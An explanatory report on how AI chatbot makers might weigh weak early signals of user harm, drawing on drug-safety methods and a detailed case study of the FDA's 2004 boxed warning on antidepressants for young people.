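# When AI Developers Should Act on Weak Early Signals of User Harm

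## What is an early signal of harm, and what makes acting on it hard?

Companies and regulators often learn that a product may be hurting people well before anyone can show that it does. A new drug usually reaches the market after a few thousand patients have tried it, so rare harms tend to appear only once it is on sale. Drug regulators have developed a discipline called pharmacovigilance to catch them. Makers of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT now face a similar problem. Families, clinicians and journalists have described users who became delusional, dependent or suicidal during long periods of chatbot use.

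Suppose a chatbot company receives a dozen such accounts in a few weeks. Some come with chat logs and one comes with a lawyer's letter. The company knows roughly how many people use its product, but it doesn't know how many of them fell ill, because most who do never write in. It also has no comparable group of non-users whose illness rate it could use for comparison. A proper study might take a year or more, but the safety team has to decide this month whether to change anything.

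The public record on chatbots is similar. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, the psychiatrist Hudon (2026) collected 71 news articles describing a total of 36 cases. Only one article cited police or medical records, and only four mentioned possible explanations other than the chatbot. Hudon later wrote in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* that nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such harms occur.

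### What counts as a signal

Drug-safety bodies use the word "signal" in a narrow sense. The usual definition comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings regulators and drug companies together to agree on methods. Its *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010) defines a signal as information from one or more sources that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, and that someone has judged "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". A signal is therefore strong enough to investigate, but it becomes a risk only when investigators have a reasonable idea of how probable the harm is.

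The number of cases needed for an early signal depends on the event. About three may be enough if the event almost never happens otherwise. For a short list of serious conditions that are often caused by drugs, such as liver failure, even one report may be enough.

Modern drug surveillance grew out of the harm caused by thalidomide, a sedative that women took in pregnancy around 1960. Doctors reported babies with severely malformed limbs before formal studies had confirmed the link. During the 1960s many countries responded by setting up systems to collect spontaneous reports, which are accounts of suspected harm from users, families, clinicians or companies. Britain created a drug-safety committee and the Yellow Card scheme. According to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*, the committee's chairman asked doctors and dentists to report any unexpected reaction.

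Thalidomide's harm was also unusually easy to detect. Phocomelia was common among exposed babies and very rare in all others, so an alert doctor could see the connection. Harm is harder to prove when the same problem is common among people who don't take the drug. Many people who take ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, develop a cough, but so do many people who don't, and CIOMS thinks it takes a large observational study to detect the drug's effect. The hardest case is a drug that adds a few cases of something already widespread. CIOMS calls proof there "virtually impossible" and lists no known example. If a chatbot pushes a small number of already troubled users into crisis, that harm would be nearly as hard to prove.

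### From a report to a decision

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes how the European Union handles suspected harms from drugs. Reports go into a database, and staff look for signals by reading individual cases or, when there are too many, by using statistics. They then validate each signal by checking whether the evidence is strong enough to justify more work. Staff remove duplicates and check whether the label already mentions the reaction. They also ask whether the timing fits, whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when the patient restarted it, and whether anything else could explain the case.

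A national authority or a lead assessor then has 30 days to decide whether the signal should go to the agency's safety committee. If it does and needs a full assessment, under the standard timetable the company has two months to supply more data and the committee has another two to weigh all the available evidence, including trials and health records. The committee then recommends what action to take, if any.

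The agency calls a signal "refuted" when assessors could not establish a causal link "at that point in time". This is much weaker than showing that the product is safe. Under the CIOMS scheme, such a signal may return to ordinary monitoring in case new information appears.

The procedure also allows for quick action. A company must notify the authorities of the most urgent problems within three working days, and the agency allows protective measures before the formal assessment is finished. In practice, regulators do act on limited evidence. CIOMS cites studies in which case reports were the only evidence behind 36% to 50% of the safety issues that led to a drug's withdrawal.

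### What a reporting ratio measures

A database with millions of reports needs a first filter. The usual one looks for disproportionate reporting, which means that one event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Reports of suicidal thoughts | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

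Suicidal thoughts account for 10% of the reports about drug X and 1% of the reports about everything else. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{20/200}{500/50{,}000} = \frac{0.10}{0.01} = 10$$

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for when such a number deserves attention. The rule requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Drug X easily meets the rule, with a chi-square of about 149.

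A ratio of 10 still doesn't show that drug X makes suicidal thoughts ten times more likely, because the table doesn't include the number of people who took the drug. The 20 reports might come from 10,000 patients or 10 million, and the ratio would be 10 either way.

The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to suicidal thoughts. If another 200 patients report nausea after taking drug X, suicidal thoughts make up 20 of 400 reports and the ratio drops to 5, though no patient's risk has changed. The reports also cover a small fraction of what patients experience. In a British survey that CIOMS cites, 0.4% of the symptoms that patients described had been reported to the national drug-safety committee.

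The ratio still has some value. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites research in which reporting ratios correlated with relative risks from epidemiological studies. Cutroneo and colleagues call the correlation weak and complain that a growing number of published papers treat the ratio as if it were a risk. Its proper use is to select cases for a person to review.

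### When the news drives the reports

Spontaneous reports depend on people deciding to send them, and news coverage affects that decision. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, measured this effect after New Zealand's drug-funding agency moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. Before any coverage, the national reporting centre received about 6 reports a month about the drug. The average rose to about 25 after newspaper stories and to 79 over the four months of television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24, and reports of dizziness, which they had not mentioned, also rose, from 0.2 to 7.

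MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect come to feel it, or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. That is plausible, since the authorities maintained that the old and new versions were pharmaceutically identical. But a count of reports can't distinguish this from another explanation, that some patients had the symptoms all along and began reporting them after learning from television that other people were doing so. Under either explanation, the sixtyfold rise in reports would not show that suicidal thinking had risen sixtyfold.

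Something similar happened in Britain with paroxetine, another antidepressant. The University of Bristol describes a jump in reports after each of three BBC *Panorama* programmes between 2002 and 2004, while five announcements by regulators over the same period produced a rise of only 5%.

Reports can still be informative after publicity, though. Viewers, mostly patients, sent *Panorama*'s producers 1,374 emails after the 2002 programme, and a co-author of *Antidepressants and Violence* analysed all of them. Many linked violent or self-harming thoughts to starting paroxetine or changing the dose. Reports that doctors sent to the regulator between 1991 and 2002 showed the same pattern. Almost all of that period came before the broadcast, so the programme is unlikely to have caused the match.

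Lawsuits seem to strongly influence which chatbot cases become public. Hudon could classify the legal action in 45 articles, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit.

### When distress comes before the product

Counting everyone who used a product would make it possible to calculate a rate of harm, but it would not remove confounding by indication, the error of blaming a product for the problems that led people to use it. For example, people who own inhalers have more asthma attacks than people who don't, because asthma is the reason they own inhalers. The error is especially severe in mental health, where the reason for seeking help can be the same as the feared side effect.

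*Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour* illustrates the size of the problem with data on people in the year before and the year after they first collected a prescription for an SSRI, the most widely used type of antidepressant. Suicidal behaviour peaked in the month before the prescription, at 67.5 events per 1,000 person-years (a thousand people observed for one year). The rate was 48.6 in the month after and 19.8 by the twelfth month.

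Whether the drug looks dangerous depends on which earlier month is used for comparison. The rate of suicidal behaviour in the first month on the drug was 4.47 times the rate in a month one year before treatment, but 0.62 times the rate in the month just before treatment. Both figures describe the same people and events, and neither baseline is fair. A year earlier, most of these patients were probably not yet in crisis. In the month just before treatment they were at their worst, and many would have improved anyway.

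Not every bad result can be explained this way. *Effect of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor treatment following diagnosis of depression* compared people who started an SSRI within 28 days of diagnosis with those who did not, among 162,267 people diagnosed with depression. Those who started had 2.9 times the risk of suicidal behaviour among 6- to 17-year-olds, and 1.59 times the risk among 18- to 24-year-olds. The older groups showed no evidence of an increase. Some confounding may still remain, because doctors tend to be cautious about medicating children, so the young people who did start were probably sicker. Randomised trials largely avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the drug, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had trials to draw on when it put its warning on antidepressants.

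Lonely and distressed people seek out chatbots too. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* treats depression as a cause of companion chatbot use, by way of loneliness. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that those who felt more supported by chatbots later reported somewhat more social anxiety. The paper does not call this an effect of the chatbots, and notes that anxious students may be more inclined to turn to AI.

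*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* presents the same puzzle in Guangzhou, China. Older adults who used chatbots for company were less lonely than those who didn't, but among the users, those who were more dependent on the chatbots were lonelier. A single survey can't show whether dependence caused the loneliness or the reverse.

### Two ways to be wrong

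Any rule for acting on such evidence will sometimes lead to errors. A false alarm occurs when a developer acts on a signal that turns out not to reflect a real harm. A missed harm occurs when a developer fails to act in time on a signal that turns out to be real. For a given body of evidence, a rule that produces fewer of one will produce more of the other.

A system that raises too many false alarms can miss real harms. The European Medicines Agency warns that very low thresholds produce more signals than staff can handle, a larger share of them false, and leave less time for the real ones. When thresholds are too high, staff discover harms late or not at all.

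Missing a real harm and raising a false alarm can both lead to deaths. *Reporting of drug induced depression and fatal and non-fatal suicidal behaviour* notes that trials before approval are too small to detect an outcome as rare as suicide, and that unfounded alarm may lead people to stop taking medicines that work. Statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, are the usual example of the second problem. MacKrill and colleagues cite studies linking negative news stories to patients giving up statins in several countries, and Danish research linking such coverage to a later increase in heart attacks and cardiac deaths.

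People rarely judge a missed harm and a false alarm alike, largely because the victims of a missed harm are easier to identify. Their parents testify, and their lawyers find the internal email in which somebody raised the problem a year earlier. The victims of a false alarm mostly can't be identified. If a man stops taking his statin after a frightening broadcast and has a heart attack two years later, neither he nor his doctor can say that the broadcast caused it. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to act early that has little to do with the evidence, just as a company with revenue at stake has a reason to wait.

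Identifying a particular person as a victim of a product can also be a mistake. A single suicide seldom shows whether the person would have lived without the drug or the chatbot.

### The range of possible responses

There are more options than acting or not acting. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with rough equivalents for a chatbot.

| Response | For a medicine | For a chatbot |
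|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Ask the company for data, or require a new study | Review conversations, or follow a sample of users |
| Inform | Write to doctors about the concern | Tell users and clinicians what the reports describe |
| Warn | Add a warning to the label | Show a warning in the app |
| Change the product | Lower the dose or alter the formulation | Retrain the model, or change how it answers a user in crisis |
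| Restrict | Rule out certain patients or uses | Bar minors, or limit long sessions |
| Withdraw | Suspend or end sales | Retire the model or the feature |

A regulator can combine these measures. The European Medicines Agency lets its committee recommend several at once, so a letter to doctors can go out while a study is still recruiting. It is harder to decide how much evidence each measure should require, partly because the table ranks measures by how much they formally take away from users, which can be a poor guide to their effects. A warning leaves patients free to keep taking a drug, but the statin studies suggest that some will stop anyway, and if the drug was protecting them, the warning has done serious harm. Critics say the FDA's warning on antidepressants did this kind of harm.

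## What did regulators know when they put the warning on antidepressants?

When the FDA ordered the boxed warning on antidepressants in October 2004, it had data from 24 randomised trials in children and adolescents, which were much stronger evidence than spontaneous reports. Taken together, the trials showed that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were about twice as common on the drugs as on placebo. The FDA had no comparable evidence about deaths, and none about how doctors and parents would react to a warning.

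### How the warning came about

Companies ran the trials because a 1997 US law gave them extra time without generic competition if they tested their drugs in children. They didn't need a positive result to qualify, and they didn't design the trials to study suicide. *FDA's Role in Protecting the Public Health* (2005), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of a September 2004 hearing, shows that an FDA reviewer had raised the question of suicide with sertraline (Zoloft) as early as 1996.

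The issue became urgent with paroxetine, sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. Andrew Mosholder, an FDA medical officer, noticed that the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had filed some suicidal thoughts and behaviour under "emotional lability". The FDA asked for clarification, and in May 2003 the company sent a new analysis that showed more of these events on paroxetine than on placebo.

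Khan, Arora and Prasad, who want the boxed warning removed, give a different account of how the FDA became concerned. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they say the BBC's *Panorama* caught the agency's attention with a programme on paroxetine in October 2002 and a follow-up in May 2003. FDA officials told Congress that their own review of the trials had raised the concern. Whichever account is right, both regulators were working from trial data by mid-2003.

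| Date | Regulator | Action |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | Britain | Advises against paroxetine for depression in under-18s |
| June 2003 | FDA | Gives similar advice while its review continues |
| September 2003 | Britain | Advises against venlafaxine (Effexor) for the same group |
| October 2003 | FDA | Reports a possible excess of suicidality on several drugs and urges caution |
| December 2003 | Britain | Advises against all SSRIs except fluoxetine (Prozac) for depression in under-18s |
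| March 2004 | FDA | Asks the makers of ten drugs to add an ordinary warning about worsening depression and suicidality |
| September 2004 | FDA advisers | Vote 15 to 8 for a boxed warning |
| October 2004 | FDA | Orders the boxed warning |
| Early 2005 | Drug companies | Put it on their labels |
| 2006–2007 | FDA | Extends it to young adults up to age 24 |

Britain went further than the FDA, but by less than the word "contraindication" suggests. Mosholder told Congress that British doctors can still use a contraindicated drug in selected cases, while in America the term basically means never. British regulators also considered benefits, and apart from fluoxetine, the drugs had shown little sign of working in depressed children.

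Sources disagree about some of these dates, mostly because they date different steps. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) puts the British decision on paroxetine in May 2003, while *FDA Deliberates Suicidality in Children on Antidepressants* (Psychiatric Times) puts it in June. June fits better because *Duty to Warn* also places the FDA's advice, which came on 19 June, only a few days after the British decision.

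Spielmans and colleagues date the boxed warning to October 2004, when the FDA ordered it. Marc Stone, Mosholder and Tarek Hammad, who all worked on the FDA's analyses and later defended the warning in an article for the Cato Institute (2026), say it has been required since 2005. The extension has two dates because the advisers met in 2006 and the labels changed in 2007. Studies that compare suicide rates before and after the warning can get different results depending on which date they use.

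### Making the events countable

The trials had no standard way of recording suicidality, the FDA's combined category of suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour. Investigators described events in many different terms and in varying detail. In July 2003 the FDA asked the makers of eight other antidepressants to search their records as GlaxoSmithKline had done, but the companies interpreted the request differently. Some classed almost everything they found as a suicide attempt, including a case in which a girl slapped herself on the face. In at least one case the people classifying events could have known who had taken the drug.

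Such errors can distort a result in either direction. If coders count harmless events as suicidal equally often in both groups, a real difference between drug and placebo looks smaller than it is. If coders know who took the drug, they may create a difference that isn't there.

Mosholder thought the data were good enough to use. By December 2003 he had found that serious suicidal events were 1.9 times as frequent on the drugs as on placebo in the depression trials, and he then recommended that the FDA discourage unapproved use in children. The division responsible for psychiatric drugs disagreed and took his presentation off the agenda of a public advisory meeting in February 2004, though another official showed the committee the underlying data in less detail. The FDA later said that presenting Mosholder's conclusion might have led patients who were benefiting from the drugs to stop taking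 them.

The FDA had meanwhile commissioned Columbia University to assemble a panel of experts on suicide. The panel reclassified every possible suicidal event using one set of definitions, without knowing whether the patient had received a drug or a placebo. The FDA also asked the companies for fuller records so that the panel would not have to rely on the cases they had first selected. When Hammad analysed the reclassified events in July 2004, suicidality was 1.8 times as frequent on the drugs as on placebo.

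Seven months of extra work had therefore barely changed the estimate. The FDA's critics in Congress could fairly say that Mosholder had been right, but nobody could have known that in January. One drug's signal had looked strong but had already weakened when its maker reanalysed the data. The committee members who met in September said the new analyses had made them more confident in the result.

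### How large was the risk?

Hammad and two FDA colleagues published the full analysis in 2006. Across all 24 trials and all the conditions studied, the risk ratio was 1.95, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.28 to 2.98. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The whole interval is above 1, so the result is statistically significant.

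The warning's text, which PsychiatryOnline (2004) printed that November, put the average risk at 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo. It described trials of 4 to 16 weeks with over 4,400 patients, some of whom had obsessive compulsive disorder or another condition instead of depression. The number of patients treated for each extra case follows from the difference between the two risks:

$$\frac{1}{0.04 - 0.02} = 50$$

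About one in 50 young people given a placebo would have suicidal thoughts or behaviour during the trial, compared with about two in 50 given an antidepressant. The interval around the difference is 1 to 3 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from one extra case per 100 people treated to one per 33.

Other accounts give a lower ratio. Spielmans and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.71 (interval 1.14 to 2.77). The main reason for the gap is probably that their figure covers 23 trials and leaves out the last trial to arrive, which had an unusually high ratio. Using odds instead of risks can't explain the gap, because the two ratios are nearly equal when events are rare (4% against 2% is a risk ratio of 2.00 and an odds ratio of 2.04).

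The number 1.71 also looks like a misprint. An estimate of this kind normally sits at the geometric midpoint of its interval. For the FDA's interval that midpoint is 1.95, as it should be. For the other interval it is

$$\sqrt{1.14 \times 2.77} \approx 1.78$$

which agrees with the 1.8 that Mosholder reported to Congress for the analysis before the last trial was added.

That last trial was the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), which the US government funded. Its researchers randomly assigned 439 depressed adolescents to fluoxetine, placebo, cognitive behavioural therapy, or both fluoxetine and therapy. Over 12 weeks, 10 of the 109 on fluoxetine alone had a suicidal event (9.2%), compared with 3 of the 112 on placebo (2.7%). The rate was 4.5% with therapy alone and 4.7% with the combination.

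TADS was the only one of the 24 trials to show a statistically significant increase in suicidality by itself. Until then, fluoxetine had seemed to be the one drug that worked in depressed children without raising suicidality. TADS confirmed that it worked but also found the risk. However, the trial recorded very few events. The FDA's analysis put its ratio at 4.62, with an interval from 1.02 to 20.92. Nine events against two would produce that ratio, while ten against three would give about 3.4, so reclassifying one patient in each group makes a large difference.

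A later paper from the TADS team seemed to shrink the risk further. Over 36 weeks, it counted 16 patients with suicidal events in the group first assigned to fluoxetine and 12 in the group first assigned to placebo. Spielmans and colleagues point out that nine of those 12 were taking an antidepressant at the time, because they had left the placebo group or moved on to treatment after the first phase ended. A note beneath one of the TADS paper's tables reports that events were significantly more common on fluoxetine than on placebo among patients taking their assigned treatment.

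### What the absence of suicides can show

No one died by suicide in the 24 trials, though people have often overlooked this. At the 2004 hearing, Representative Diana DeGette said Mosholder had found that children were twice as likely to commit suicide on antidepressants. He corrected her, because his analysis had counted suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and there had been no suicides.

However, the absence of deaths is only weakly reassuring. When an event does not occur among *n* people, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 4,400 patients, that is roughly 1 in 1,500 over a few weeks, or nearly 700 deaths per million young people treated. The trials could not have detected an effect on suicide much smaller than that, whether the drugs caused or prevented deaths.

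The trial patients were also unusual. Spielmans and colleagues note that most trials excluded young people who were actively suicidal, and that clinicians saw participants very regularly. A teenager prescribed an antidepressant by a busy family doctor may be more ill and have nobody checking on them the following week.

It is also unclear how well suicidal thoughts predict death by suicide. George Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, object to combining mild thoughts and serious attempts in one measure. They cite a review of more than 70 studies in which suicidal thoughts predicted later suicide poorly. Spielmans and colleagues reply that such thoughts do predict later attempts among adolescents. Both claims can be true, because a symptom can raise the risk of a rare outcome even if most people with the symptom never experience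 that outcome. But because the link to suicide is uncertain, nobody can convert one extra case of suicidality per 50 patients into a number of deaths.

Regulators had some direct evidence about adults. FDA researchers had examined completed suicides in 234 trials of 20 antidepressants for adult depression and found no apparent increase among patients taking the drugs. That finding could not establish whether the drugs increased suicide risk in children, particularly if their effects change with age.

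### The age pattern in adults

After the paediatric finding, the FDA asked companies for their adult trials. Stone and colleagues pooled 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 adults, again using blinded classification of events. They published the results in 2009. Among adults under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times as high on antidepressants as on placebo. There was little overall effect between 25 and 64, and the drugs appeared protective from 65 onwards.

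This age pattern makes the paediatric result more believable. Sloppy recording could explain the excess in children only if its effect faded in young adults and reversed in the elderly. A real effect that weakens with age is a simpler explanation. Goodman and Storch (2020), in a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, suggest that the maturing brain may react differently to these drugs, though they describe the research as inconclusive. Goodman chaired the FDA's psychiatric-drug advisory committee when it recommended the boxed warning.

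According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Should Add Age Modification To Antidepressant Suicidality Warning, Committee Says*, the committee that reviewed the adult data in 2006 advised the FDA to say on the label that the risk did not appear to extend beyond young adults and that older patients might be protected. The risk declines gradually with age, so the cut-off at 24 is a practical choice and doesn't mark a sudden change in risk.

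### The dispute over how strong the evidence was

The main result that the advisers saw in 2004 was statistically significant. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad write in their Cato Institute article that the pooled ratio of 1.95 had a p-value below 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. They were replying to Khan, Arora and Prasad, who call the data "mixed and inconclusive" and say that it was not statistically significant.

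The critics have a better argument about individual drugs. Their rejoinder, the Cato Institute's *Barriers to Care Remain* (2026), reproduces figures from slides that Hammad showed the committee. For six of the drugs, the interval included 1, although paroxetine was borderline. The trials of bupropion (Wellbutrin) recorded no suicidal events, yet bupropion carries the same warning.

Small trials would often give inconclusive results even if every drug doubled the risk. Suppose 300 patients take a drug and 300 take a placebo, and 12 patients on the drug and 6 on the placebo have suicidal events. The risk ratio is 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.3. With 2,200 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to about 1.4 to 2.9. Mosholder told Congress in 2004 that the numbers for single drugs were too small to support as much confidence as the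 combined figure, but that almost all the drugs showed at least some excess risk.

A pooled average across nine drugs can't establish that each of them carries the risk, and the FDA acknowledged that results varied even between trials of the same drug. The advisers recommended a warning for the whole class because the data could not rule out a risk for any single drug. This precaution was reasonable, because a warning limited to drugs with significant results would have favoured those that companies had studied least.

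Two ways of measuring suicidality also gave conflicting results. The depression questionnaires used in the trials included an item on suicidal thoughts, and answers to it showed no increase on the drugs. In GlaxoSmithKline's own analysis of its paediatric trials, 3.4% of patients on paroxetine had suicide-related events, compared with 0.9% on placebo, but the questionnaire items showed no difference. Spielmans and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires are too insensitive, and they quote two senior FDA officials who thought the same. A sceptic could answer that patients with more side effects talk to trial staff more, so staff hear about more of their suicidal thoughts. The Columbia panel's reclassification of events couldn't correct for this, because it covered only events that someone had recorded.

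Khan, Arora and Prasad also complain that nobody outside the FDA has been able to check the analysis. Khan says he asked Stone for the underlying data in 2005 and 2006 and was refused, and that Stone later told him the data were confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information law. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad say that readers can check every major claim against public data or peer-reviewed papers, but Khan wanted to redo the analysis from the original data. His complaint is fair, especially since Stone, Mosholder and Hammad helped produce the evidence for the warning they defend. However, secrecy doesn't mean the result is wrong, and outside experts did control how events were classified, through the Columbia panel.

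The FDA's reviewers may have become more cautious by the time they published their findings. According to Psychiatric News, the 2006 paper presented a direct link as less certain than Hammad's original 131-page analysis had. The 2006 paper's conclusion refers to a "modestly increased risk".

### What the advisers were deciding

By September 2004 the advisers largely agreed about the signal, concluding that the increased risk applied to all the drugs studied. They advised against banning paediatric use because some patients needed access to treatment. They split 15 to 8 over whether to put the warning in a box.

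That vote depended partly on a prediction about how people would behave. Goodman thought the warning was worthwhile because it would "raise the threshold" for prescribing, Contemporary Pediatrics reported. He also cautioned that such strong warnings might cause a backlash, according to the Associated Press (2004). Sixteen years later, he and Storch wrote that the intention had never been to discourage appropriate prescribing. Raising the threshold is compatible with that intention only if doctors mostly withhold the drugs from patients who don't need them, and the committee had no data on whether they would.

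Regulators also didn't know how much a young patient would lose by going without an antidepressant. Of the seven drugs that companies had tested for depression in children and adolescents, only fluoxetine had met the FDA's standard for effectiveness. FDA officials warned Congress against concluding that the others were useless, since about half of apparently well-run trials fail even for antidepressants that work in adults. If the other drugs did little for children, a fall in prescribing would cause few deaths and might prevent some suicidal crises. But if they worked and the trials had failed to show it, the same fall could leave seriously depressed teenagers without effective treatment.

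## Did the antidepressant warning do more harm than good?

Critics say the boxed warning frightened doctors and families, so doctors diagnosed and treated fewer young people for depression, and some who went without care died by suicide. The evidence that diagnosis and treatment fell is fairly good, but the evidence about deaths is much weaker. The most quoted estimate, 5,958 extra suicides, depends on an assumption about how suicide rates would have changed without the warning.

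Much of the research on harm from the warning comes from a group around Stephen Soumerai and Christine Lu, health-policy researchers at Harvard. Their main opponents are the psychologist Glen Spielmans, lead author of *Duty to Warn*, and Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, whose 2026 exchange with Khan, Arora and Prasad appeared in *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine.

### Young people received less care

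In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), Soumerai's group reviewed the research and found 34 studies, 11 of which met their standards for limiting bias. Seven of those 11 recorded falls of 20% to 50% in antidepressant treatment, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Warning labels on antidepressants could have unintended consequences*. Doctor visits for depression and depression diagnoses also fell.

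Other treatment doesn't seem to have made up for the fall in antidepressant use. Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014) say in a letter to the BMJ, *Authors’ reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche*, that earlier studies found no compensating rise in alternatives to medication among young people.

The group prefers to use interrupted time series. Researchers fit a trend to the years before a policy, extend it past the policy's start date, and treat a sudden departure from that trend as the policy's likely effect. This is better than comparing one year before with one year after because it accounts for a rate that was already rising or falling.

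Spielmans and Parry (2021), in *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides*, object that the fall in treatment was tiny, at less than one percentage point of all adolescents in the group's own data from 11 health plans. Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues (2021), in *Response to “Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides”*, reply that fewer than 2% of adolescents were taking the drugs to begin with, so the relative fall was more than 30%. Both figures are correct. The relative fall better shows how much treatment changed, but the absolute fall limits how many people that change could have hurt.

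The harm also depends on which patients lost treatment. Spielmans and Parry cite one study in which prescribing did not fall for children whose parents described severe impairment, and another in which it fell for patients with milder or less specific diagnoses but not for adolescents diagnosed with major depressive disorder. If these findings are right, doctors were doing roughly what the FDA's advisers had hoped.

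Soumerai and colleagues reject both studies because each had only three data points from before the first advisory, too few to establish a trend. The second study has another problem if doctors became reluctant to diagnose major depression at all. The patients who still received that diagnosis would be unusually ill, so their steady treatment would be weak evidence about how everyone else was treated. The fall may have spared the sickest patients, but nobody has shown this convincingly.

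The two sides also disagree about how long the fall in prescribing lasted. Spielmans and Parry cite data showing that prescribing to young people had returned to its earlier level by 2009, and Stone, Mosholder and Hammad put the recovery at about 2011. Soumerai's group replies that use had been climbing steeply before 2003, so a return to the old level still left it below the level projected from that trend. But nobody knows how long the climb would have continued, so the comparison becomes less reliable with each year.

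### Closer monitoring did not follow

The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely when they started an antidepressant. Only one of the 11 studies in the 2024 review measured whether doctors did so, and it found no evidence that monitoring had increased. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the reviewers urge caution because so little research exists on the question.

One negative study can't settle whether the warning achieved its main intended benefit, but two decades later there is no good evidence that it did.

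Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, writing for the Cato Institute, describe how the warning could prevent a prescribing mistake. A doctor whose patient becomes suicidal soon after starting an antidepressant may assume that the depression is getting worse and raise the dose. The warning alerts doctors that the drug may be the cause. Preventing even some of these mistakes would be useful, but a study of national suicide rates would be unlikely to detect the benefit.

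### The warning, the publicity and the marketing

Care fell after the warnings, but the BBC's programmes, news coverage and lawsuits all came before the boxed warning, and any of them could have discouraged doctors and parents. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, attribute the fall to the warnings and "widespread media coverage" together. Soumerai told Psychiatric News, in *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (2020), that the warnings had spread fear and stigma among young people, parents and clinicians.

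Public statements can also overstate the risks listed on the label. Dawson and Pies point out that the US health secretary wrongly told Congress that the boxed warning on SSRIs includes homicidal behaviour.

Stone, Mosholder and Hammad think marketing may explain much of the fall in prescribing. Popular brands were losing patent protection, and manufacturers cut promotional spending by about 35%, or $800 million, between 2004 and 2006. Prescribing fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54, though the warning was about children. It rose among people aged 55 and over, at a time when companies were shifting promotion towards patients who would soon qualify for Medicare's new drug benefit.

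Marketing probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Lu, Simon and Soumerai report a smaller fall among adults the warnings did not target, which suggests that something specific to young people also contributed. But frightening news about children could easily have affected how doctors treated adults, so the fall among adults doesn't show that marketing was responsible.

The existing studies can't separate the effect of the boxed warning from that of the publicity, because the whole country got both within months of each other. The effect of marketing would be easier to isolate. Companies lost patents on different drugs at different times, so a researcher could compare prescribing of drugs that companies had stopped promoting with prescribing of drugs they still promoted.

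This uncertainty weakens Khan, Arora and Prasad's case for moving the same information into the label's ordinary warnings section. If headlines caused most of the harm, moving the text now would not undo it. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad add that no published evidence shows that a warning carries less clinical or legal weight outside a box.

Khan, Arora and Prasad argue that the boxed warning matters because doctors fear being sued. In their Cato Institute article, they say that a doctor who withholds an antidepressant can cite the warning in court, while a doctor who prescribes one has no comparable protection. They also suggest that doctors avoid diagnosing major depression for the same reason. That would fit the fall in diagnoses, but they defended the point with anecdotes in their later Cato Institute reply.

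### Did more young people attempt suicide?

Health-plan records often don't show whether an injury was deliberate, so Lu, Zhang and colleagues counted poisonings by psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on the mind) as a stand-in for suicide attempts. They found that these poisonings rose among young people after the warnings, but completed suicides did not change in any age group.

Psychotropic drug poisonings are a poor proxy for suicide attempts by young people. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist quoted by PsychiatryOnline, said that most suicide attempts in this group don't involve psychotropic drugs and that most poisonings with those drugs aren't suicide attempts. He also noted a recent rise in accidental stimulant poisonings, which could have increased the count without any change in suicidal behaviour.

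Lu, Simon and Soumerai checked the measure in three health systems with better records. It captured roughly 30% to 60% of recorded suicide attempts. Among adolescents, 62% to 80% of the poisonings it counted were deliberate overdoses. They argue that missing many attempts makes a real change harder to detect but does not create a false one.

That is true only if the measure misses about the same share every year and the mix of poisonings stays constant. Suppose it counts 100 poisonings in a year, of which 70 are deliberate. If accidental poisonings then double from 30 to 60, the count rises to 130 with no extra suicide attempts. Olfson's point about stimulants describes this kind of change.

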